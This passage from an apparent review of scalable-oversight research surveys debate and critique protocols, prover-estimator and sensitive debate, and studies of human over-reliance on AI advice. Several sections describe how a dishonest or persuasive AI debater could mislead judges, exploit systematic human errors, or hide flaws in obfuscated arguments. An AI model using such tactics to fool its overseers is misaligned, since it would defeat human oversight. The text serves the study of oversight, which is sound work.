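Several judges may do better than one if they make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their human judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate but never met, and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, a net gain of only two groups after the debate.

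Majority voting exaggerates a debate's effect on judges' accuracy. If a debate raises the accuracy of three independent judges from 40% to 60% each, the accuracy of their majority vote rises from 35% to 65%. A panel does worse than a single judge if its members are usually wrong.

Discussing a debate with other people did not make human judges more accurate. Carro and colleagues had judges talk in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Few judges changed their minds, and about as many moved towards the truth as away from it.

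Discussion among copies of the same AI model was riskier. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a judge who alone had the wrong answer. This happened even though the lone judges with right answers were more confident on average. When the panel had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

In panels made up of different models, lone judges with wrong answers gave way more often than those with right answers (26% against 19%). The contrast between uniform and mixed panels was clear with seven judges, but with three it could have been chance. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so either the models or the personas may have made the difference. Until someone tests the two separately, it is sensible to collect every judge's vote before any discussion and to avoid panels made up of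 copies of one model.

### Why the studies disagree

Recchia and colleagues tested their interventions under harder conditions. Their judges knew the model's answer, which was right 75% of the time, so copying it was a good strategy. In the consultancies run by Rahman, Carro and their colleagues, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, so copying the consultant's answer was no better than guessing.

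In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong, combining the cases where the consultant agreed and disagreed with the judge. The second figure is almost the same as the 38% in Recchia and colleagues' first study. If the consultant had chosen its own side and been right 75% of the time, and judges had reacted to it in the same way, their accuracy would have been 0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37%, or about 72%. That is slightly better than the 70% they achieved with debate, so debate's ten-point lead would have disappeared.

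Overall accuracy hides an important difference, because an overseer needs judges most when the model is wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, 750 of them right, the same figures imply these mistakes:

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved | 157 | 75 |
| Right answers rejected | 120 | 224 |
| Total mistakes | 277 | 299 |

With debate, judges make more mistakes in total but approve less than half as many wrong answers. Debate is the better choice if approving a wrong answer is more than about 1.3 times as bad as rejecting a right one. This estimate assumes that judges do equally well whether the model's own answer is right or wrong. But the model probably makes its mistakes on harder questions, so judges may catch fewer of them than this estimate implies.

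### Protecting judges from a wrong answer

Judges should record a judgment before they see the model's answer, because afterwards they may not be able to tell what they would have concluded alone. Suppose a judge working alone is right 73% of the time, the model is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes on two-choice questions are independent. They will agree on about 62% of questions, and 89% of those shared answers will be right. The remaining 38% will include nearly three-quarters of the model's mistakes, so a second judge can concentrate on those questions. In practice, their mistakes will overlap more, because judges and models find some of the same questions hard.

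Recchia and colleagues' participants all gave a first estimate before they saw the model's answer and still moved towards its mistakes, so a quick guess is not enough. Judges should also do their research before seeing the answer. Neither main group in the second study did this, so nobody knows how much it would have helped them. Judges should probably give their first judgment as a probability, without a written defence. *Debunking* found that misinformation lasted longer when people had thought of reasons to support it, and a judge who starts out wrong could become attached to their own reasons in the same way. If judges must see the possible answers early, the protocol can give them arguments for each one and hide which the model prefers.

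Critics should also offer a correct alternative when they point out a flaw. The critic of the tree-building program did this, but the critic of the grid program gave the judge nothing better to replace the faulty formula.

Offering a replacement answer can also make a false alarm more convincing. Research on misinformation mostly tests true corrections, so we can't use it to estimate this risk for an AI critic that is often wrong. The replacement should therefore be something the judge can check, such as the right output for a particular input. If a critic finds a flaw but can't identify the right answer, it should state this, and the judge should be able to reject the original answer without choosing another.

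Developers can measure the risk by adding alternatives to only some flags, then comparing how often judges accept valid flags and false alarms in each group. They should also test what judges do after the verdict. For example, they could ask a judge that has rejected a cost estimate to write a budget that depends on that cost. If the rejected figure appears in the budget, the judge has accepted the correction without using it.

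## Checking a critique versus trusting the critic

A judge can treat a critique as a claim and verify it, or treat it as testimony and weigh the critic's word against the author's.

Suppose a model writes a program to identify leap years, and the program answers yes for every year divisible by 4. But a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 1900 was not one. One critic says only that the program is wrong. Another says that it answers yes for 1900 and should answer no.

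A judge can check the second critique in a minute by running the program on 1900 and looking up the rule, so the critic's record doesn't matter. The first critique is only as reliable as the critic. In the earlier example where a quarter of answers were wrong, a flagged answer had only a 57% chance of being wrong. The judge could look for a failing year without help, but the program is wrong for only three years in every 400, so trying twenty random years would reveal the error about 14% of the time.

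Trusting a critic without checking can still be worthwhile. A judge who always copies a critic that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, which may be much better than the judge could do alone. But the judge will repeat all of the critic's mistakes, and has no protection if the critic has a reason to mislead. A claim the judge has verified is useful even if the critic is usually wrong.

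As with the grid program, a critic's verdict can be right even though its reason is false. If the second critic had named the year 2000, the judge would have found that the program correctly answers yes, but the program would still be wrong for other years.

### Evidence from a hidden text

Early debate experiments suggest that critics help most when they can give the judge evidence. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, two AI models saw the same image of a digit and argued about which digit it was. They took turns revealing pixels to a weaker model, the judge, which did not have to trust either debater because it could see the pixels. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reports that the judge was right 89% of the time after six rounds, compared with about 59% when it saw random pixels.

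Text debates did less well at first. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that reading one or two rounds of arguments for competing answers did not make people more accurate on hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) then tested debates in which the debaters, but not the judge, could read a story. The debaters quoted passages to support their answers, and debate did better than consultancy. According to Quanta Magazine, AI judges in Khan and colleagues' study were right 76% of the time after debates between models optimised to be persuasive, compared with 54% without debate.

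In some versions, the judge saw verified quotations, which the experimenters had confirmed were in the story. This stops a debater from inventing evidence, but the judge still has to decide what the words mean. A character who says "I never went to the station" may be lying, even if the quotation is genuine.

Hiding the story also gives debaters an advantage that an AI critic may not have in practice. Someone judging a program can usually read all the code but lacks the skill to find the bug. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate in 2024 on tasks that included mathematics and coding, with nothing hidden from the judge, its lead over consultancy was smaller. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, add that debate could even do worse in such cases than having the judge answer alone.

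The debaters in these studies also differed in skill, so the hidden text may not explain the whole pattern. Michael told Quanta Magazine that Khan and colleagues had made their models good enough at debating for results to appear.

### A critic and a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested critics in the harder setting, where the judge can see everything. They used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid for a new one. They checked the programs against hidden tests and the puzzle answers against the official grids.

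A model called the proposer wrote an answer. A second copy of the same model, the critic, read it and said whether it agreed and why. The two then wrote two rounds of speeches, each without seeing the other's speech for that round. A weaker model then read everything and ruled on the answer. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its answer and there was no critic.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which counts performance on right and wrong answers equally. The F1 score for wrong answers is

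F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

where hits are the wrong answers that the judge rejects, false alarms are the right answers that it rejects, and misses are the wrong answers that it approves. The F1 score for right answers uses the same formula with the roles reversed, and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

Suppose 75 of 100 programs are right. A judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 75%. Its F1 is 0.86 for right programs and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43. A second judge approves 65 of the right programs and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is only slightly higher, at 80%, but its macro-F1 is 0.73. Macro-F1 is therefore low for a judge that approves nearly everything, even if most of the programs are right.

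However, macro-F1 can rise merely because a judge rejects more answers at random. A judge who tossed a coin would score 0.47, more than the judge who approved everything. The table therefore also gives the judges' two kinds of mistake as shares of all answers. Arrows run from consultancy to debate, and numbers such as 122B are model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected |
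|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% |

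Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings. Judges approved far fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, so they had not just become harsher. In the last two pairings, the changes in macro-F1 were too small to distinguish from zero, though the experiment could have missed a real gain of three to five points.

The first Qwen result depends partly on how Elasky and colleagues instructed the judge. They originally told it to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example independently. With a simpler prompt, the judge's score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 in consultancy but hardly changed in debate, which cut debate's lead to 7.3 points. The original prompt had apparently made the judge worse at working without a critic. The researchers consider 7.3 the more reliable figure for this pairing. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with a simpler prompt, so those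 gains could shrink too.

Debate's lead also shrank when a model as large as the critic replaced the judge. It fell to 3.3 points with the original prompt and to 1.9 with the simpler one, and the 1.9-point lead could be chance. The stronger judge without a critic scored almost as well as the weaker judge with one. Anyone with a stronger judge they trust may therefore gain little by adding a critic. The case for a critic rests on situations where the strongest available models themselves need checking.

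The proposer's one-sided defence helped the Opus judge recognise right answers, but also made wrong ones more convincing. When the judge saw only an answer, it wrongly rejected 21.0% of all answers and wrongly approved 16.0%. When it also read the defence, it wrongly rejected 2.5% and wrongly approved 27.7%. Adding a second consultant, who defended a separate answer, did not reliably help either, so debate's gains did not come simply from giving judges more to read.

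Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, a judge that saw only the answer and that statement reached the same verdict as after a full debate on 94% to 99% of questions. For the larger Qwen models, a full debate cost about $0.059 per problem and the short version $0.021. For getting a verdict, paying for rebuttals made no measurable difference, though they might still be useful in training, which the study did not test.

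### Did the judges check?

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge verifies the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

To measure verification, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' responses and fill in a questionnaire, with questions such as whether the judge had worked anything out independently. The last column below shows the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done so, first in consultancy and then in debate. The other columns, calculated from the paper's error counts, show how often the judge and critic were wrong.

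| Proposer and critic / judge | Judge's errors, seeing only the answer | Critic's errors | Judge's errors after debate | Correct verdicts with verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 22% | 11% | 12% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 9% | 8% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 37% | 22% | 19% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 17% | 20% | 17% | 82% → 31% |
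| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 25% | 24% | 22% | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was far more accurate than the unaided judge, and the judge nearly always did some checking. In the other two, the critic was about as accurate as the judge or slightly worse, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. The drop was largest for the gpt-oss judge, which often did its own work when it saw only the proposer's statements but relied on the debaters' statements when the critic was included.

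The error rates, however, do not show that checking produced the gains, because judges who blindly trusted a good critic would have scored nearly the same as these judges, who apparently checked. A judge who ignored the program and copied the larger Qwen critic's verdict would have been wrong 11% of the time, slightly less than the real judge's 12%. Out of about 120 puzzles each, the Gemini judge made one fewer mistake than its critic and the Opus judge made three fewer, which could easily be luck.

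The evidence for verification therefore comes from the transcripts, and some of them are convincing. For example, the judge of the tree-building program tested a request that neither debater had tried. But a judge can also decide first and write out a supposed check afterwards. When the same judge saw the program without a critic, it ticked off claims in a table after barely testing them. No human reviewer confirmed Claude's ratings, so the large differences between pairings are more reliable than the exact percentages.

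The study also cannot separate the effects of its two conditions, because both held in three pairings and both failed in two. A better test would pair an accurate critic with a judge that tends to defer, or plant false claims in a good critic's statements and count how many the judge catches. Experimenters should also report how well the judge would have done by copying the critic. If the judge does no better than that, its checking has not improved the verdicts, though it may still offer some protection against a critic that has learned to mislead.

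Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions on a small set of answers with known verdicts before using debate on a new task. This is sensible because five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. In every pairing, the judge and critic also came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots. The judges were all AI models, and every answer had a definite verdict. The results may not apply to research plans or policy advice, where a critic may have no failing input to offer.

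Even for code, the answer key can be wrong. The researchers tried another set of 1,140 programming tasks, BigCodeBench, and an AI-led review found problems in the instructions or tests of 646. The instructions for one task called for a value for every day in a range, including both end dates, so 1 to 10 January should give ten values, but the test checked for nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge approved them, and the test marked them wrong. An experimenter who hadn't read the test would have recorded this as the judge's mistake.

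### When checking goes wrong

A specific critique looks more trustworthy than a bare objection, but its details can be false. In one of the debates, a critic worked through a correct program line by line and concluded that it would print −1 instead of 3, because the critic had skipped a line that reduces a counter. When the proposer pointed this out, the critic repeated the mistake. A judge who trusted the critic's steps without checking them against the program would have rejected a correct answer.

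Critics in the code debates objected to correct programs in 3% to 11% of all cases, compared with less than 2% for the puzzles. Elasky and colleagues think this is because a false account of what a program does can easily sound plausible, while a false rule for a puzzle has to fit several worked examples.

Judges can invent flaws too. In another debate, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program worked. The judge overruled them on the grounds that the program would overwrite the last item in a list when a certain value was −1, but the line directly above that step prevents this. The judge then worked through an example twice and got two different outputs, both wrong.

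The judges could not run the programs, so they had to reason about what the programs would do. For code, the simplest remedy is to require the critic to name an input, the program's output and the correct output, and then run the program on that input. This would have exposed both the critic's false −1 and the judge's imaginary bug. Even then, the judge has to work out the correct output from the problem.

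The judge must also choose the right check. In at least 89% of the cases where judges approved a wrong puzzle solution, they had accepted the proposer's rule and confirmed only that the solution followed it, when they should have tested the rule on the puzzle's own examples. Judges who approved faulty programs had often run through only the test cases the debaters mentioned. Elasky and colleagues suggest asking the judge to name the check that would best distinguish the proposer's account from the critic's.

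A judge too weak to check anything may do better by letting stronger models settle their disagreement. Jiang and colleagues studied expert-level questions on which two models disagreed and at least one was right. In ordinary debate, each model had to defend its first answer, and judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. When the models instead looked for the specific point on which they disagreed and could change their answers, judges were right 62.1% of the time.

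This method relies heavily on the models' testimony, because the judge will usually accept whatever they agree on. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth. If a persuasive model convinces an honest one of a wrong answer, the judge hears no objection. The method may suit models that make honest mistakes, but it gives little protection against a deceptive one.

### Flaws that a critic cannot locate

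The strongest argument for debate is that it can narrow a large dispute to something a judge can check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large software change. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value. The code's author traces the function step by step, the critic disputes a step that uses an outside library, and eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

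This works only if the critic can find the flaw. In an obfuscated argument, the critic knows that the conclusion is false but cannot tell which step is wrong. Suppose Alice claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice divides all the smaller numbers above 1 into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which. If he picks a range, Alice can divide it into ten smaller ranges and make the same claim about each.

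In the earlier debate about counting primes, Bob could always say which half of Alice's count was wrong, because in theory he had unlimited computing power. A real critic has to guess. If each step has ten parts, only one of which is false, and the debate goes down three levels, a critic guessing at random will reach the false claim once in 1,000 debates.

Bob can still say that there is an error somewhere, but the judge has to take his word for it. A dishonest critic could say the same about a correct argument, and a judge who cannot inspect every step cannot tell the two cases apart. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 2020 report by Barnes that flawed arguments of this kind arose naturally in experiments, so they are not just a theoretical concern.

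### Scoring doubt

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that the critic no longer has to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the claim she picked until they reach one a human can judge directly. At each level, Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she was wrong.

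Suppose Alice makes ten smaller claims, one of them is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she has a nine in ten chance of being right and gaining 0.1, and a one in ten chance of being wrong and losing 0.9. Her expected gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

so hiding the flaw earns her nothing. If all ten claims were true and she knew it, she would gain 0.1 every time. Bob therefore pays a price for doubting claims that Alice knows to be true.

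However, the penalty may be too small. If Alice's conclusion needs all ten claims to be true, Bob can reject it by expressing only a little doubt about each one, so an honest Alice could lose with a correct argument. To guarantee that she can win, the protocol requires her argument to be stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. The parameter ρ (rho) measures the argument's instability. If a conclusion needs all of its ten supporting claims, ρ is 10. If it needs support from only a majority of studies, and two-thirds support it, ρ is about 4 however many studies there are.

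The protocol gives two guarantees. First, an honest prover who has a stable argument and can correctly answer every smaller claim can earn a positive reward against any estimator. Second, for any dishonest prover, some estimator with only moderately more computing power can ensure that the prover gains almost nothing on average by lying. Only the first guarantee requires a stable argument, so the protocol rejects some correct arguments to avoid accepting false ones.

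Both guarantees have important limits. The second holds only on average over many questions, so the estimator may fail on a particular one. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Nobody could use its method to construct one, because the method needs the true answers, so training would still have to find the estimator. The theorem in the original 2025 preprint had an error in its definition of stability, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in July 2026.

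### Random checks of a robust argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a later protocol that gives stronger guarantees for the same kinds of argument. Alice states whether each smaller claim is true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses at once, or pick one of the smaller claims at random and continue the debate on that. He is more likely to pick the claims on which the conclusion depends most.

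Suppose Alice says that a statistical method is justified because 66 of 99 published papers soundly support it, and everyone agrees that a majority is enough. If the method is not justified, at most 49 papers can really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of finding a false claim, without knowing beforehand which ones are false. The protocol does not allow Alice to claim support from only 50 papers, because a single false claim would then overturn her conclusion and Bob would have to check all 50.

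In a debate with d levels, Bob catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρ^d, which is one in 64 when ρ = 4 and there are three levels. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that she was dishonest, and about 190 debates would give Bob a 95% chance of catching a dishonest Alice at least once. If every claim splits into 99 smaller ones, checking everything would mean examining 970,299 claims.

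Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol works for each individual question. Honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgment only by asking people questions can do much better, because the number of questions must grow roughly in line with ρ^d.

If a program works only when all its parts do, ρ is as large as the number of parts, so the protocol offers no shortcut. The same is true of a mathematical proof in which every step is essential. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical claims by computer and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. A programmer can also make the case for a program more robust by supplying many overlapping tests, so that the case doesn't depend on any single test.

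### What the protocols assume about judges

Both papers are purely theoretical, and both treat human judgment as an oracle that correctly answers any simple enough question a debater asks. Even a small rate of human error would undermine the calculation above. Suppose the judge gets 5% of the final questions wrong at random. An honest Alice would lose 5% of debates, and a dishonest one might lose only about 6.4%. A single loss would no longer prove that Alice was dishonest, and telling the two apart would take thousands of debates instead of 190.

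Repeating the debate only helps with random errors. If judges share a false belief, as many people did in the experiments on prior beliefs, they will give the same wrong answer every time. A dishonest debater could also learn which questions people tend to get wrong and steer the debate towards them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as a problem for future protocols to solve. Until then, developers could measure judges' error rate on the small questions on which debates end, and use it to decide how much to trust a verdict.

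## What to show a judge: evidence, reasoning, verdict or confidence

A judge's error rate depends partly on what the critic shows them. A critic can present its whole case, including its verdict and confidence, or only the evidence it found, leaving the judge to draw a conclusion. Researchers who compare these options look for over-reliance, which means accepting an adviser's claim when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which means rejecting a claim that is right. A display that reduces one often increases the other.

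### Fact-checking with an AI's help

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared several displays. They took 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written for users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers decided whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

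The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers without specialist training were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using people's votes for these sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the AI's search results and quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

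Routing by confidence misses the mistakes that the AI is confident about, because nobody checks them. These figures imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, and only 111 of them were in the 280 sentences that went to people. Even perfect human judges would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

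### How a verdict misleads

Jain and colleagues tested ten conditions on the low-confidence sentences, with about 70 people in each. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw a "debate" between two outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts. The table shows how often individuals were right in three of the conditions. The 45% figure is calculated from the others in its row.

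| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Adding the reasoning and verdict helped people most when the AI was right, but did a lot of harm when it was wrong. People also over-relied on a verdict shown with only a confidence score. A verdict alone did not do statistically significant harm. One plausible explanation is that a verdict gives people an answer to copy, and the reasoning or score gives them a reason to copy it. The score should have made people cautious, because it was never above 62% on these sentences and the display described even 65% as "low".

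Software had confirmed that each quotation was genuine, as in the debates with verified quotations, so people could draw their own conclusions from it. A quotation can also help when the AI's conclusion is wrong. If the AI finds a page with the right date but misreads it, someone who sees the quotation can still get the date right. Raw search results without selected quotations did not help (68.7%), and people took longest with them.

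The debate did not help either (64.9%), but it did not cause over-reliance. People may have ignored it, since it had twice as much text as the next longest display. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue both sides, so this is weak evidence about debate in general.

The harm from the full output is better established than the benefit of the quotations. Of the nine kinds of help, only quotations significantly improved overall accuracy, and nine comparisons have roughly a one in three chance of producing at least one such result by luck. Quotations were also not significantly better overall than the full output.

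The best display probably depends on how often the AI is right. If people reacted the same way to other sentences, and the AI was right more than about 74% of the time, judges would be more accurate overall with the full output than with quotations. But they would still catch fewer of the AI's mistakes with the full output, which matters more if those mistakes are serious.

### When judges improve

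Quotations no longer made a significant difference once the workers had more practice. In a later round with the same pool of workers, individuals without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, they scored 74.1%, and seeing the full output with a confidence score reduced that to 70.0%.

Practice may also explain part of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The ratings without help came from the first round, while those with quotations came from a later experiment that was open to people who had already taken part. In the final round, routing achieved 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations.

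A display that helps new judges can therefore slow down or mislead experienced ones. The AI will change too. Jain and colleagues built their fact-checker on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so people may now do better than the AI on fewer sentences.

### Noticing a mistake without changing a rating

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether experts notice an AI's mistakes and what they do next. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points higher or lower. They later removed the cases that experts could not fairly have checked, which left 26 planted errors.

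The experts disagreed with the AI on 44% of the planted errors and 10% of its correct scores. They caught 55% of the errors of four points but only 29% of the errors of two points. Yet they changed their own scores about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%).

Dong and colleagues conclude that "detection does not imply revision", but not revising can be the right response. An expert who gave a video a 4 and recognizes that the AI's score of 1 is false should keep the 4. An expert who ignores the AI will also keep it, so an unchanged score doesn't show whether the expert noticed the false score.

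Anyone monitoring judges should therefore ask them directly whether they agree with the AI. If one in ten of the AI's scores is wrong, then at the rates in this study, a score that an expert disagrees with has a 33% chance of being wrong, compared with only 12% for a score that prompts an expert to change their own. Recording only the changes would discard most of the useful information. Dong and colleagues suggest using disagreement as a signal that a case needs another review.

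Failing to act is more dangerous when the AI's answer takes effect by default. If an editor notices an error in an AI's draft but leaves the text alone, the error gets published. In that setting, the software should prompt the editor to resolve each disagreement before approving the draft.

The AI did find some real problems. It flagged a biology video for putting DNA copying in the wrong stage of cell division, an error all 12 experts had missed. On scores the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's output. But no group rescored the videos without the AI, so some of this improvement may have come from seeing the material twice. One researcher also set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, which may have favoured the AI.

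### The cost of checking

People may over-rely on an AI because checking it takes more effort than it seems to be worth. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

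In small mazes, showing the path made no difference, probably because people could solve the maze about as easily as check the path. In the largest mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Describing the path in words ("left, up, right") did not help, since people had to trace each step themselves. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version.

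Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance. The AI in this study was right in 75% of the mazes, so checking its answer could raise earnings only in the other 25%. Compared with copying the AI, a check that always found the right exit would add an average of 12.5 cents per maze at the higher rate but only a quarter of a cent at the lower one, which hardly justifies any effort.

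Jain and colleagues did not find the same effect. They offered fact-checkers a bonus equal to their hourly pay for at least 80% accuracy, but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on the AI. Researching a claim may have taken more effort than the bonus was worth. Some people may also have checked and still been misled, which the cost-benefit account does not explain. The mazes avoided this problem because the AI's path always revealed any mistake, which a bad argument in prose rarely does as clearly.

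### Making people think first

Another approach is cognitive forcing, or interrupting people so that they think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people had to answer before they saw its suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

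When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of people who chose its ingredient from 64% to 48% and raised the share who chose the right one from 8% to 27%. People who had no AI chose the right one 49% of the time, so forcing removed only part of the harm from the AI's wrong suggestions. Overall accuracy hardly changed (56% without forcing and 57% with it), which implies that forcing made people about five points less accurate when the AI was right.

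People also found the forcing designs more complex, and tended to do best on the AI's mistakes with the designs they liked and trusted least. If an organisation lets its judges choose their own software, they may therefore pick the design that protects them least. Buçinca and colleagues report that, on the task as a whole, forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. However, both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the right ingredient (21 and 17 points). The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence here that answering first works better than waiting.

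Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce bias from AI advice on whether psychiatric patients might become violent. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who considered changes, but not significantly fewer than those who had no exercise. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, they were less accurate than those who had no exercise. Participants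 thought considering changes was more helpful than looking for assumptions. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions exercise, but their results do not establish that it is better than no exercise.

Forcing makes people spend more effort, but it does not necessarily give them a better way to find the flaw. Someone who cannot tell whether a legal argument is sound may still be unable to tell after waiting 30 seconds.

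### When reasoning helps

Reasoning can be more useful when judges can check it on the page. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles and revealed an AI's help in stages. Accuracy was 37.0% before they saw the AI's answer, 49.8% after they saw it, and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, which did not make them more accurate.

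The same researchers got a very different result with verbal logic questions from a law school admission test. People who saw the AI's reasoning as well as its answers were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answers. The AI was right on 60% of the questions. When it was wrong, people found the right answer 47.5% of the time with its reasoning and 27.5% without. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference was large.

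Reasoning helped here but misled Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers, perhaps because readers can check each step of a logic problem using only the question, while checking a claim about the world usually requires outside evidence. Neither study tested this explanation.

Reasoning can also distract people from evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Participants found the underlying documents most useful whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less often when they also saw an explanation. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people opened a source link only 22% to 28% of the time. A critic should therefore quote the relevant passage instead of only linking to it.

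Another option is to show arguments for and against several answers without recommending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) asked people to identify which German law a social media post broke. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments about several laws were right 74% of the time, compared with 46% for those who saw one recommendation and a reason for it. When the AI was right, people who saw the recommendation did slightly better (86.7% against 82.0%), which could be chance. People also answered faster with the recommendation, taking a median of 204 seconds instead of 236. On these figures, showing several options gives higher overall accuracy unless the AI is right more than about 86% of the time.

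### A staged display for critiques

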